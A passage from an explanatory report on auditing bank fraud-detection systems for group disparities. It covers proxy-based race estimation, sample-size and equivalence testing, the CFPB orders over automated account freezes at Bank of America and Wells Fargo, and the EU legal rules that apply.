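4. They multiply both sums by the same random number and send them to the product team, which decrypts and divides them. If the sums are 20 and 10,000 and the random number is 7, the product team sees 140 and 70,000, and still gets 0.2%.

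LinkedIn then uses resampling to test whether chance could explain a gap between groups. The testers draw rows at random from the matched table, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have as many rows as the original table. They total each group's encrypted values in the new table, repeat the whole process about 1,000 times, and send the totals to the product team to decrypt. The middle 95% of the resulting rates gives a range for each group. LinkedIn reports a disparity if the ranges don't all overlap.

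This rule is stricter than an ordinary test at the 5% level. With two groups of equal size, the ranges separate only when the gap is about 2.8 times its standard error, while the ordinary test needs 1.96 times. When the ordinary test has an 80% chance of finding a gap, this rule has only about a 50% chance.

A bank could adapt the method by using one row per cardholder, with her number of wrongful blocks and her number of legitimate payments in place of the 1. This would give the correct denominator. It would also keep each cardholder's payments together in the resampling, which matters because they aren't independent.

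### What LinkedIn found

LinkedIn has used the system to audit two ranking models and found no statistically significant differences between groups in either. One audit tested whether a model ranked people from some groups too low, and the other tested whether recommendations were equally good for viewers from each group. Neither audit used the false positive measure.

In the second audit, every group's quality score was below 80% of the average for all users. LinkedIn says the likely reason is that it had to leave out people abroad and in certain US states, so the people it audited differed from its other users.

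The false positive measure appears only in a demonstration on a hypothetical model, with rates of 0.121% for White members and 0.126% for Black members.

The researchers checked the encrypted calculation by running a ranking metric on synthetic data with known answers, and every result was within 0.0003 of the correct value. They attribute the difference to rounding and to noise they added to the data. A bank would need to repeat the check on its own rates, because an error of 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points, would be more than half the gap between 0.20% and 0.25%. The check also doesn't test the proxy, because the researchers generated the group probabilities at random. The ranges from resampling don't account for errors in the proxy either.

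### How a proxy distorts a gap

Many audits assign each person to their most likely group. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), for example, describes how Meta assigns a person to a race when BISG gives that race a probability above 50%.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have false positive rates of 0.20% and 0.25%. A proxy labels 80% of the people in each group correctly, and its errors are unrelated to who gets blocked. The customers it labels A are then 80% A and 20% B, so their false positive rate is 0.8 × 0.20% + 0.2 × 0.25%, or 0.21%. The rate for those it labels B is 0.24%. The measured gap is therefore 0.03 percentage points, which is 60% of the real gap of 0.05.

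Proxy errors can also make a gap look larger than it is. In an example by Chen and colleagues, a lender approves everybody in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, so the lender approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B. An auditor who assigns people to the most likely group for their address would label everybody in the rich neighbourhood A and everybody in the poor one B, and find approval rates of 100% and 0%.

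The table compares that method with weighting by probability, the approach LinkedIn uses. The third row is another example from Chen and colleagues, in which the lender favours group B within each neighbourhood but approves more people in the rich one.

| Example | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card blocks, proxy errors unrelated to blocking | 0.05 points | 0.03 | 0.018 |
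| Loans that depend only on neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| Loans that also favour group B | 10 points | 46 | 18 |

Weighting is exact only if people with the same surname and address have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. If members of group A do better than their neighbours from group B, weighting understates the gap. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications, using address alone as the proxy. Weighting understated the gap in approvals between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while assigning groups by threshold overstated it. Raising the threshold to 90% left 63% of applicants without a group and increased the overstatement.

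In the card example both figures are too low, so the true gap does not necessarily lie between them. If a fraud model relies heavily on where people live, assigning customers to their most likely group will probably exaggerate the gap. If the model responds to habits that differ between neighbours from different groups, both methods will probably understate the gap. Xin and colleagues found errors in both directions when they compared proxies with voters' self-reported race in data on car insurance premiums in North Carolina.

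Kallus and colleagues proved in 2022 that proxies alone can give only a range for the true gap. For card blocks, that range is so wide that it is nearly useless. In the example above, a million legitimate payments under each label would include 2,100 wrongful blocks for one label and 2,400 for the other. Since each label covers some people from both groups, all 4,500 blocks could have happened to group A, or all to group B. The data are therefore consistent with a gap of up to 0.45 percentage points in either direction, nine times the real one.

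The measured gap shrinks further when one group is a small minority. If group B is 10% of customers and the proxy is again right for 80% of each group, only 31% of the people it labels B belong to group B, and the measured gap is 28% of the true one. An auditor who assigned each customer to their most likely group would put nobody in group B, because a customer labelled B is still more likely to belong to group A.

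### How many payments a comparison needs

Even with perfect group data, a bank needs a lot of payments to detect a gap this small. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

payments per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from setting the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For rates of 0.20% and 0.25%, the test needs about 141,000 legitimate payments per group. These would include only about 282 wrongful blocks in one group and 352 in the other.

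The formula assumes that payments are independent, but payments by the same cardholder are not. Suppose each cardholder makes 30 payments, and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of 0.05. A customer with one wrongful block then has about a 5% chance of a block on any other legitimate payment, instead of 0.2%. The bank has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.05, or 2.45, so it needs about 345,000 payments per group, from 11,500 cardholders.

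The proxy adds to this. Shrinking the gap to 60% of its size multiplies the required sample by 1 / 0.6², or about 2.8.

| Legitimate payments needed per group | Groups recorded | Proxy right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent payments | 141,000 | 392,000 |
| 30 related payments per cardholder | 345,000 | 959,000 |

A bank with a million payments a day could still reach these numbers for two large groups. But the numbers apply only if the bank knows which blocks were wrongful. If it finds out only by releasing 2% of blocked payments, it needs about 50 times as many payments.

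### Small and intersecting groups

Waiting longer doesn't make up for having too few cardholders in a group. If the correlation between a cardholder's payments stays at 0.05, they never provide more information than 20 independent payments. The bank therefore needs at least 7,050 cardholders in each group to detect the gap between 0.20% and 0.25%, or about 19,600 if it uses the proxy.

Suppose a bank has a million cardholders and 1% of them, or 10,000 people, belong to a minority. That is enough for a comparison, but if the bank splits the minority by sex and into four age bands to check whether young women in it fare worse, each subgroup has only about 1,250 people. If the rate for the rest of the customers is 0.20%, a subgroup's rate would have to reach about 0.33% for the bank to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a month of data. Even with unlimited data on the same people,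 the subgroup's rate would have to reach 0.30%.

Merging groups can give a test enough data, but it can also hide a problem that affects only one of them. In one of its audits, LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members because the test needed enough neighbouring pairs in the ranking from each combination of groups. If a system treated Native American members badly and the others well, the combined result could look fine.

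Testing every subgroup separately also produces false alarms. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* limits them with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the subgroups by p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least as large if there were no real gap. With 50 subgroups and a 5% limit on the expected share of false flags, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.001, the next below 0.002, and so on. The procedure flags every subgroup up to the last one that passes. If the two smallest p-values are 0.0004 and 0.0015 and all the others are above 0.05, it flags two subgroups. The paper proves that this works for groups that don't overlap, such as women under 25 and women over 25. The proof doesn't cover an audit that tests women and under-25s as separate groups, since some customers are in both.

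### Why a non-significant gap does not show equality

Suppose an auditor has 20,000 legitimate payments from each of two groups and finds 40 wrongful blocks in one group and 50 in the other. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the auditor reports that the system treats the groups equally.

The data don't support that conclusion. The 95% range for the gap runs from 0.04 percentage points in group B's favour to 0.14 percentage points against it. At the top of that range, group B's rate would be about 70% higher than group A's. With so few payments, the test would miss a real gap between rates of 0.20% and 0.25% about four times out of five, and a bank could make the test easier to pass by auditing less data.

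To show that a gap is small, the bank has to state beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate, then test the claim that the real gap is at least that large. If the data contradict that claim, the bank has evidence that the gap is within its tolerance. If there is too little data, the bank fails the test, which gives it a reason to collect more.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* includes a test that a bank can use this way. It gives every observation the same weight, then works out how far the weights would have to change for the gap to equal the tolerance. The further they have to change, the larger the test statistic. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the statistic has to exceed 2.71. With thousands of observations, it is close to the square of an ordinary calculation:

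statistic ≈ ((tolerance − observed gap) / standard error)²

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 percentage points, and the bank finds 800 wrongful blocks in one group and 840 in the other, each out of 400,000 legitimate payments. The gap is 0.01 points with a standard error of 0.0101, so the statistic is about 15.6 and the bank passes. With the same rates but only 20,000 payments per group, the standard error is 0.045 and the statistic is 0.8, so it fails. An ordinary test would find no significant gap in either case, but only the larger sample shows that the gap is small. The bank should run the test in both directions, since either group could be worse off.

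These figures assume that payments are independent, and they allow for chance variation in both groups. The paper's formula allows for this variation only in the group under audit, which would make the result look too certain when the comparison group is no larger. The mistake described above also appears in the paper's certification procedure, which certifies a model as fair whenever the test finds no significant difference. Almost any model would therefore pass if the dataset were small enough.

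Even with plenty of data, using a proxy can let a bank pass a fairness check it should fail. If the proxy shrinks gaps to 60% of their real size, a real gap of 0.07 points appears as 0.042, which is within the tolerance of 0.05. To compensate, the bank would have to lower the tolerance to 0.03. It can calculate that correction only if it knows how accurate the proxy is and how the proxy's errors relate to blocking.

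### Whether to collect the data

The simplest way to avoid these errors is to ask customers which groups they belong to. The bank then needs far fewer payments to measure a gap, can study smaller groups, and doesn't have to guess whether a proxy exaggerates or hides the gap. If it neither records groups nor uses a proxy, it could block one ethnic group's payments twice as often as other customers' for years without noticing.

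There is also a serious case against holding such data. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* lists the risks: somebody could identify individuals from published totals, the company could reuse the data to discriminate, regulators could penalise it, and users could lose trust. These harms fall hardest on the groups the audit is meant to protect, and the risk grows as the company collects more data and keeps it longer. The danger is greater for a bank than for most companies, because it would hold customers' ethnicity alongside records of where they travel and what they buy.

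Proxies don't remove the privacy problem. According to the evaluation of Meta's system, anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can calculate the BISG estimate, because the method is public. Encryption therefore does little to keep the estimate secret. It is more useful for protecting survey answers and preventing either team from linking a named customer's estimated race to the payments the bank blocked.

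BISG also depends on US census tables, so a European bank couldn't use it unchanged. The relevant categories differ between European countries and may include migration status, religion or Roma descent. A bank there would have to ask customers for this information, if the law allowed it.

A voluntary survey could be enough for large groups. If 6% of a million cardholders answered, the same rate as at LinkedIn, the bank would have 60,000 people. If they were split evenly between two groups and made 30 payments each, the bank would have 900,000 payments per group, well above the 345,000 needed. But customers who distrust the bank, perhaps because it has blocked their payments before, may be the least likely to tell it their ethnicity. Inviting a random sample and following up with those who don't reply would probably give better evidence than leaving an optional question on the website.

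The bank could give the answers to a separate team, encrypt them as LinkedIn does, and delete the matched table after each audit. But LinkedIn found that testing its two-team system cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable system run by one team. A smaller bank might prefer to have an outside auditor run the survey and report only the rates, though its customers would then have to trust the auditor as well as the bank.

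## Account freezes at Bank of America and Wells Fargo

A wrongly blocked payment usually delays a customer by minutes or hours. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, issued orders against Bank of America and Wells Fargo, whose responses to suspected fraud had cut customers off from their money for weeks. The cases concern prepaid cards and deposit accounts, not credit cards. Both banks agreed to the orders without admitting or denying the findings, so the facts below are the regulator's account, and no court has tested them.

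### How a filter replaced investigation at Bank of America

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states on prepaid cards. If a thief used a card, its owner could report the payment to the bank as an error, and the bank had to investigate. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Bank of America, the bank could at first investigate by comparing the payment's location with the customer's home and habits, checking cash machine footage and contacting the customer.

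Error claims surged in the summer of 2020. From 28 September, Bank of America ran them through an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim met any of them, the bank automatically found that no error had occurred and froze the account. The order does not name the indicators, and the CFPB's press release, *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, mentions only a "simple set of flags", so outsiders cannot judge how well the indicators distinguished fraudulent claims from genuine ones.

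The bank did have a fraud problem. The CFPB describes widespread identity theft against people entitled to benefits, and criminals who had obtained benefits and then filed false error claims to get more. The bank was right to deny claims from the criminals, but not from the victims. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that establishing fraud would require reviewing individual accounts in detail, which it called "unmanageable" at that volume.

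Until June 2021, the bank relied on the filter alone to deny about 188,000 claims. These claims all came from customers who meet the order's definition of wrongly denied. The order gives no total that includes correct denials, so nobody can calculate the filter's precision from it.

In late September or early October 2020, the bank also ran the filter on Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid since April. It changed its finding on more than 11,000 of them and took the money back. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for customers who asked.

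### Why customers could not undo the freezes

A customer with a frozen account could not spend her benefits or receive new ones. In California, the bank's letter denying her claim did not mention the freeze. From December 2020, the bank sent a second letter several days after the freeze, but some customers never received any notice that their accounts were frozen.

Californians could report a stolen payment only by phone, and customers whose accounts were frozen also spent hours on the phone. Cardholders nationwide waited almost two hours on average to reach the claims division between May and July 2020, and more than an hour between September and December. The bank advertised help 24 hours a day, but the claims division closed at night and on Sundays.

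Customers in California who got through generally learned that they had to verify their identity with the state's employment department. In July 2020, that department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or about two calls per employee for every minute of a 40-hour week. In August it answered and resolved 1% of its calls. Bank staff met with the department dozens of times that summer but did not mention the filter before switching it on.

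A customer could avoid the department only if a complaint about hardship reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

Some customers went months without their benefits. According to the CFPB, the consequences included late fees and missed bills, and in some cases eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car. On 18 March 2021, the bank began suspending cards instead of freezing accounts (the order calls this a block). A suspension also stopped every transaction, but customers could lift it by verifying their identity directly with the bank. The automatic denials continued until 8 June.

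### The penalties and the present status of the order

The CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million. On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it $125 million. The CFPB also ordered the bank to repay claims it had wrongly denied and compensate customers for the time they had spent without access. The CFPB estimated that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Customers with larger losses could submit evidence to an independent administrator.

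Under the CFPB's order, the bank may not deny a claim on these cards or freeze an account solely because of an automated filter. It must consider all relevant information about a claim and let Californians verify their identity with the bank itself, including at its branches. The OCC (2022) also told the bank to improve how it manages complaints across the company.

Hill (2026) reported in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* that the OCC ended its order in June 2026. This does not necessarily mean the bank met every requirement, because the OCC (2026) says it ends an order when a bank has complied, when the outstanding requirements have become outdated, or when it has moved them into a new order.

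The CFPB's order appears to remain in force. It lasts at least five years, to July 2027, unless the CFPB ends it early, and the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* case page listed no termination in June 2026. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) ended a separate Bank of America case about mortgage data.

### Whole-account freezes at Wells Fargo

The freezes at Wells Fargo went on for much longer but attracted less attention, because they were a small part of a case about car loans, mortgages and bank fees. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo, from at least 2011 to October 2016 the bank typically responded to a suspicious deposit by freezing the customer's entire account and any others she held there.

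The freezes affected more than a million Wells Fargo customers, who lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average before the bank closed their accounts and returned the balance. Wells Fargo agreed to pay them over $160 million, with at least $150 for each customer or group of joint owners. It also paid a $1.7 billion penalty, but the CFPB did not specify how much of that was for the freezes.

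Wells Fargo had already changed its practice by the time of the order. The CFPB required it to hold the suspicious deposit, or use another restraint short of a full freeze, whenever this was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank could still stop all payments from an account if circumstances justified it.

This order is no longer in force. Wells Fargo (2025) announced its termination on 28 January 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Terminates 2022 Consent Order Against Wells Fargo* reported that the CFPB's page listed it as expired, terminated or dismissed.

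### Employee review that may have changed nothing

The CFPB gave two descriptions of how Wells Fargo chose which accounts to freeze. In its press release, it blamed "a faulty automated filter's determination". In the order, it said that the bank relied largely on an automated system that identified suspect accounts "for employee review". Both descriptions could be accurate if employees opened the cases and nearly always agreed with the system. The order does not include how long they spent on each case or how often they disagreed, so this is a guess.

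A review step is weak evidence that anyone exercised judgement. If employees release 1% of the accounts that a system refers to them, either the system is right 99% of the time or the employees are approving its choices without checking them. The bank can find out which by asking other staff to examine a random sample of those accounts without seeing the first decision or the system's score. If the first reviewers released 5 of 500 accounts and the second group would have released 150, the first review was nominal.

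Reviewers also need suitable options. An employee who doubted a deposit but saw nothing wrong with the rest of the account would have wanted to hold only the deposit. If reviewers could usually only freeze the whole account or do nothing, even a careful one could not have prevented most of the harm. Logging the available options, the time spent and the reviewer's reason makes this sort of problem visible.

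Staff could probably have properly reviewed these freezes, unlike card payments, which need an answer within seconds. A million freezes spread evenly from January 2011 would be about 470 a day. At 12 minutes each, reviewing them would take 94 hours a day, or the working day of about 12 people. The system may have referred many more accounts than the bank froze, but the bank could have held the deposit while someone reviewed the account.

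At Bank of America, nobody reviewed the flagged claims before the bank denied them. The CFPB banned the bank from acting "solely" on a filter and also required it to consider all the relevant information. The second requirement makes it harder for the bank to comply only on paper by having an employee confirm each result.

### Why the size of the action matters as much as the error rate

On its case page, *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A*, the CFPB says that the bank froze accounts unfairly "when lesser restraints were available". The CFPB gave no figure for how many of the suspicious deposits were legitimate, and its objection to the freezes did not depend on one.

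Suppose a customer has $2,600 in a current account and $1,500 in savings, and then pays in a suspicious cheque for $400.

| Action | Money she cannot use | Money she can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on the cheque | $400 | $4,100 |
| Freeze on the current account | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Freeze on both accounts | $4,500 | $0 |

If half of all such cheques are genuine, holding only the cheque withholds an average of $200 of legitimate money per case. If only 5% are genuine, freezing both accounts withholds an average of $4,120, because every freeze also blocks $4,100 that nobody suspects. Perfect detection would reduce that average only to $4,100. The bank can therefore help honest customers far more by choosing a smaller action than by improving its detection.

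Holding only the deposited cheque assumes that the rest of the customer's money is safe and legitimately hers. If a thief has taken over the account, the balance is still exposed, and a wider freeze makes sense. The bank therefore needs evidence about the account as well as the deposit before it freezes everything.

Bank of America's response was similarly out of proportion. A customer who reported one unauthorised payment could lose access to all her benefits. The bank could avoid paying a false claim just by denying it. Freezing the account was a way to stop people who had obtained benefits with stolen identities from spending them, and that called for separate evidence.

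How long an action lasts matters too. In the card example, the bank wrongly blocks 1,998 payments in every million. If each block left a customer without her card for 98 minutes, as in the Montreal case, the total would be about 136 customer-days, slightly less than the 140 from ten wrongful two-week account freezes. A card bank should therefore chart suspended cards and frozen accounts separately from blocked payments, because a few hundred extra freezes would be hard to notice in a total made up mostly of single payments.

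### Which logged figures could have revealed the harm

The orders do not describe what the banks monitored, so the analysis below is an inference from the orders' dates and figures. It assumes that the banks logged the relevant events.

| Figure | Earliest warning at Bank of America | Earliest warning at Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting times and unanswered calls | May 2020, before the filter existed | Unknown, as the order has no data on calls |
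| Freezes per day | 28 September 2020 | Possibly none, if the number was steady |
| Share still frozen after 14 days | 12 October 2020 | Two weeks after the bank began counting |
| Share later reversed | Some weeks after the first denials | Probably none, as freezes typically ended in closure |
| Complaints | Weeks or months | Weeks or months |

The phone records were the earliest warning at Bank of America. Waits averaged almost two hours in May and June, so customers could not report errors promptly even before the bank began creating more of them. The bank could see from these waits that an appeal by phone would fail, without knowing whether any claim was genuine. Unanswered calls also make other figures look better than they are, because customers who give up are not counted as claims or complaints.

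From 4 October to 2 December 2020, Bank of America failed to freeze flagged accounts as it had intended, and it froze them together on about 17 December. The order doesn't say when staff noticed. A daily comparison of flags with freezes would have shown the mismatch on the first day, and could also have caught a fault that froze accounts without any flag. A daily count of freezes alone would have been less useful, because it would have jumped when the bank switched on the filter, as managers expected.

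At Wells Fargo, a control chart of freezes might have stayed flat for years because the harmful practice was routine. The number of customers with frozen accounts at any one time would have been harder to dismiss. With 470 new freezes a day, each lasting two weeks, it would have been about 6,600.

An average time to release can hide a backlog because it leaves out accounts that are still frozen. If a bank freezes 1,000 accounts and after two weeks has released 100, each after five days, the average is five days, but 900 customers are still waiting. Managers ought to see the share of accounts still frozen after 14 days, which is 90% in this example. The same measure was available by New Year's Eve for the accounts that Bank of America froze in December.

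The share of decisions later reversed is the closest of these figures to an error rate, but it needs to be calculated both over all denials and over only those reconsidered. Suppose a bank denies 10,000 claims, reconsiders 1,000 at the customers' request, and reverses 600. It has reversed 6% of its denials and 60% of those it reconsidered. If the reconsiderations were correct, the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on the 9,000 customers who did not ask. Reviewing a sample of their cases would narrow the range.

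The reversal rate would have been misleading at Wells Fargo, because closing an account does not count as reversing the freeze. Tracking what happened to the suspicious deposits would have been a better check. If the deposit was a cheque, the bank would often have learned within days whether the other bank had paid it. Payment doesn't prove that a cheque was genuine, because a forged one can be returned later, but a high share of paid cheques would have been a reason to review the freezes.

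Bank of America could have run an even better test within days of launch. The filter rejected more than 11,000 Californian claims that the bank's staff had already investigated and paid. Some of the investigators' findings were probably wrong, given how much fraud there was. Reopening 200 of these cases before taking money back from anybody would have shown roughly how often the investigators were wrong.

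Automatic denials can also corrupt the records a bank uses to judge its fraud system. In the card example, the system blocks 700 frauds and misses 300, which customers dispute, so recall is 70%. If the bank wrongly rejected 100 of those disputes, it would log only 200 missed frauds, and measured recall would rise to 78% even though the system had caught no more fraud. Customers who hear that reporting a theft can lead to a freeze may also stop reporting thefts, which would raise the figure further.

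### What a working appeal adds

An appeal limits the damage from an error the bank has not otherwise noticed, and it gives the bank a label for the case and often an explanation. To appeal, the customer has to know about the freeze and reach someone with the authority to lift it. Before March 2021, most of Bank of America's customers in California had no one with that authority to contact. Mistaken freezes became much easier to correct once these customers could verify their identity with the bank, even though the filter was no more accurate.

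Criminals also appeal freezes, so a bank cannot release every account whose holder calls. Checking identity catches people using somebody else's name, but not a genuine cardholder who lies about a payment. The bank can let that customer use the money that isn't in dispute while it investigates the claim.

Appeals also favour people who are good at complaining. Bank of America's hardship exception is an extreme case, since it depended on a politician, a lawyer or a journalist taking an interest. Phone queues have a milder effect of the same kind, because someone with a job, little phone credit or limited English is less likely to spend hours on hold.

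Differences in successful appeals distort the data as well as the outcomes. Suppose a bank wrongly freezes 100 accounts in each of two groups, and 60 customers in the first group appeal successfully but only 20 in the second do. If the log counts only successful appeals as errors, it will show three times as many errors in the first group, although the real numbers are equal. A model trained on those labels will be less likely to freeze accounts in the first group than in the second.

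Public complaints have the same bias, but they can reach people outside the bank. The CFPB says public complaints helped it detect some of Wells Fargo's violations, though it doesn't say whether the freezes were among them. In August 2026 it said it would stop publishing the text of complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Without that text, journalists and researchers will find it harder to spot patterns across customers, although each bank can still read its own complaints.

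When an appeal shows that an indicator wrongly froze an account, a bank can reduce the bias by searching the log for every account frozen for the same reason and reviewing those too, whether or not the owners have called. Bank of America could have done this for the more than 11,000 California claims on which it had taken back refunds, since it already had the customers' names, the amounts and the findings of its own earlier investigations.

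## What the law requires of an automatic payment block

The orders against Bank of America and Wells Fargo concerned customers who lost access to their money for weeks. The law offers much less to someone whose bank wrongly blocks one purchase. The woman from Lyon, for example, was stopped by her bank from buying €180 headphones in Montreal. She may want to know the reason, have a person review the decision, or find out whether the bank blocks people like her more often than others. EU law governs what her French bank owes her, even though the shop is in Canada. An American customer in the same shop would have different rights, and they would depend on whether she paid by credit or debit card.

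### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. Point 5(b) of the annex covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores. It still excludes systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud", according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with this year's changes.

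The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply to a card fraud system. A company that builds a high-risk system must make it log events automatically, design it so that people can oversee it, and examine its training data for bias. A bank that uses one must appoint competent overseers and keep the logs for at least six months. People whom a decision significantly harms can ask what part the system played in it.

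The fraud exception probably excludes fewer systems than it seems to. A fraud model estimates whether the cardholder is the person paying, not whether she repays her debts, so it might well fall outside point 5(b) even without the exception. The exception matters more for a system with two jobs, such as screening card applications for both stolen identities and likely defaults. The European Commission has issued *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) to help with classification. According to Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a system escapes the high-risk category if fraud detection is its main purpose. A bank that also used its fraud scores to set credit limits would have a weaker case for avoiding that category.

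Even credit scoring systems don't have to meet the high-risk rules yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Banks must already support their staff's understanding of AI, including staff who run fraud systems, but the Omnibus softened this duty too, and banks don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

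### What her bank has to tell her

The customer's best source of information is an older law that isn't about AI, the EU's second payment services directive. Under Article 79, a bank that refuses a payment has to notify the customer at the earliest opportunity. If possible, it also has to give the reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind the refusal. Under Article 68, a bank that suspends a card has to give its reasons beforehand or immediately afterwards, unless this would compromise security, and has to restore or replace the card once the reasons no longer apply.

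A text message saying that the bank had refused €180 in Montreal because of an unusual location would probably satisfy the directive, which doesn't entitle her to the score, the threshold or the rule. She might therefore never learn that her streaming renewal looked like a purchase in France, which is the mistake she would need to correct. She could ask for a copy of her personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the copy would probably include the logged inputs. The bank normally has a month to reply.

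The EU is replacing these payment rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the text in May 2026, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026). Finologee, a software vendor, expected the regulation to be officially published in the second half of the year and most of its rules to apply 21 months after it enters into force. On that timetable, they would take effect between April and October 2028.

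Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published* describes stronger duties for banks to monitor transactions, with a duty to refund linked to failures to monitor. These duties should encourage banks to look harder for fraud, but they also give banks a reason to lower their thresholds and block more honest customers.

### Whether she can demand a human review

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The Montreal block was certainly automatic, whether a model or a hand-written rule produced it. It is less clear whether a refused purchase affects the customer significantly.

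European data protection authorities, in their 2018 guidelines, consider how far a decision changes someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Recital 71, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Waiting 98 minutes to use a card again is much less serious. The answer could be different if she had been buying medicine or a ticket for the last train home, if the system blocked her every week, or if the bank froze her whole account. The EU's Court of Justice doesn't seem to have ruled on a card payment, so this is a judgement about where the line probably falls.

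In December 2023, the court ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores and argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. A company that sells fraud scores to banks could therefore also fall under Article 22. But the person in the SCHUFA case had been refused a loan, so the judgment doesn't establish that a refused purchase is significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

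A bank also can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm every score. Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. If Wells Fargo's employees did little more than approve the filter's output, their review would not have met that standard.

Even a block with significant effects can be lawful. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the customer has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise. EU technical standards from 2018 require banks to monitor payments for fraud, but they contain few safeguards for a customer whose payment is refused, so a bank would probably prefer to rely on the contract. If it does, the customer has the right to have a person look at the decision, to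 give her side and to contest it.

An employee who can read the log and restore the card that afternoon would be enough. Nobody has to approve the payment before the shop gets its answer. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would strengthen the bank's position.

If Article 22 applies, she is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that a company has to explain which of the person's data it used and how, in terms she can follow, and that a formula alone is not enough. If the company says this would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh the secret against her right to an explanation. The dispute began when a phone company refused someone a contract costing €10 a month.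 This suggests that a small sum doesn't rule out a significant effect, although the court wasn't asked to decide that.

### Challenging a group disparity in Europe

EU law forbids discrimination based on ethnicity or sex in services that companies offer to the public. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage counts as indirect discrimination, which is also forbidden, unless the company shows that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For religion, age and disability, customers mostly have to rely on national law.

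A case about electricity meters shows how this might apply to fraud controls. In a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, the supplier CHEZ put its meters six or seven metres up because of tampering and illegal connections, so even customers who had never tampered with a meter could not reach theirs. Elsewhere it put them at 1.70 metres. In 2015 the Court of Justice accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the practice could still be discriminatory if it went further than necessary. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court. A fraud model that relies heavily on postcodes could raise a similar problem.

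A card customer has to produce facts that suggest discrimination before the bank has to justify itself, and those facts are hard for her to get. Everyone in the Bulgarian district could see the meters, but a cardholder can see only her own blocked payments and can't compare them with other customers'. The evidence she needs is in the bank's false positive rates for each group, which the bank may never have calculated.

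### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Until this year, a European bank had a legal reason not to calculate those rates for ethnic groups. The GDPR generally forbids processing data on ethnicity, religion, health and certain other subjects without explicit consent or another specific justification. The AI Act created a justification for detecting bias, but only for companies that build high-risk systems, which left out fraud detection. (Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list, so banks could already compare men with women.)

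The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, extended the justification to other AI systems. The new Article 4a lets a bank process sensitive data if strictly necessary to detect or correct a bias that could violate fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs, which describes a fraud model trained on the results of its own blocks.

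The bank has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent anyone from reusing the data, and the bank protects it with measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the bank documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The bank deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
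- The bank's records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on sharing makes it harder for a bank to have an outside auditor run the survey, though the bank might argue that an auditor acting on its instructions is not another party. The deletion rule suits a single audit better than continuous monitoring, since a bank that repeats the comparison every year may have to ask its customers again. Using a group proxy, such as an estimate of ethnicity from a surname and address, probably doesn't avoid the conditions, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic counts as sensitive.

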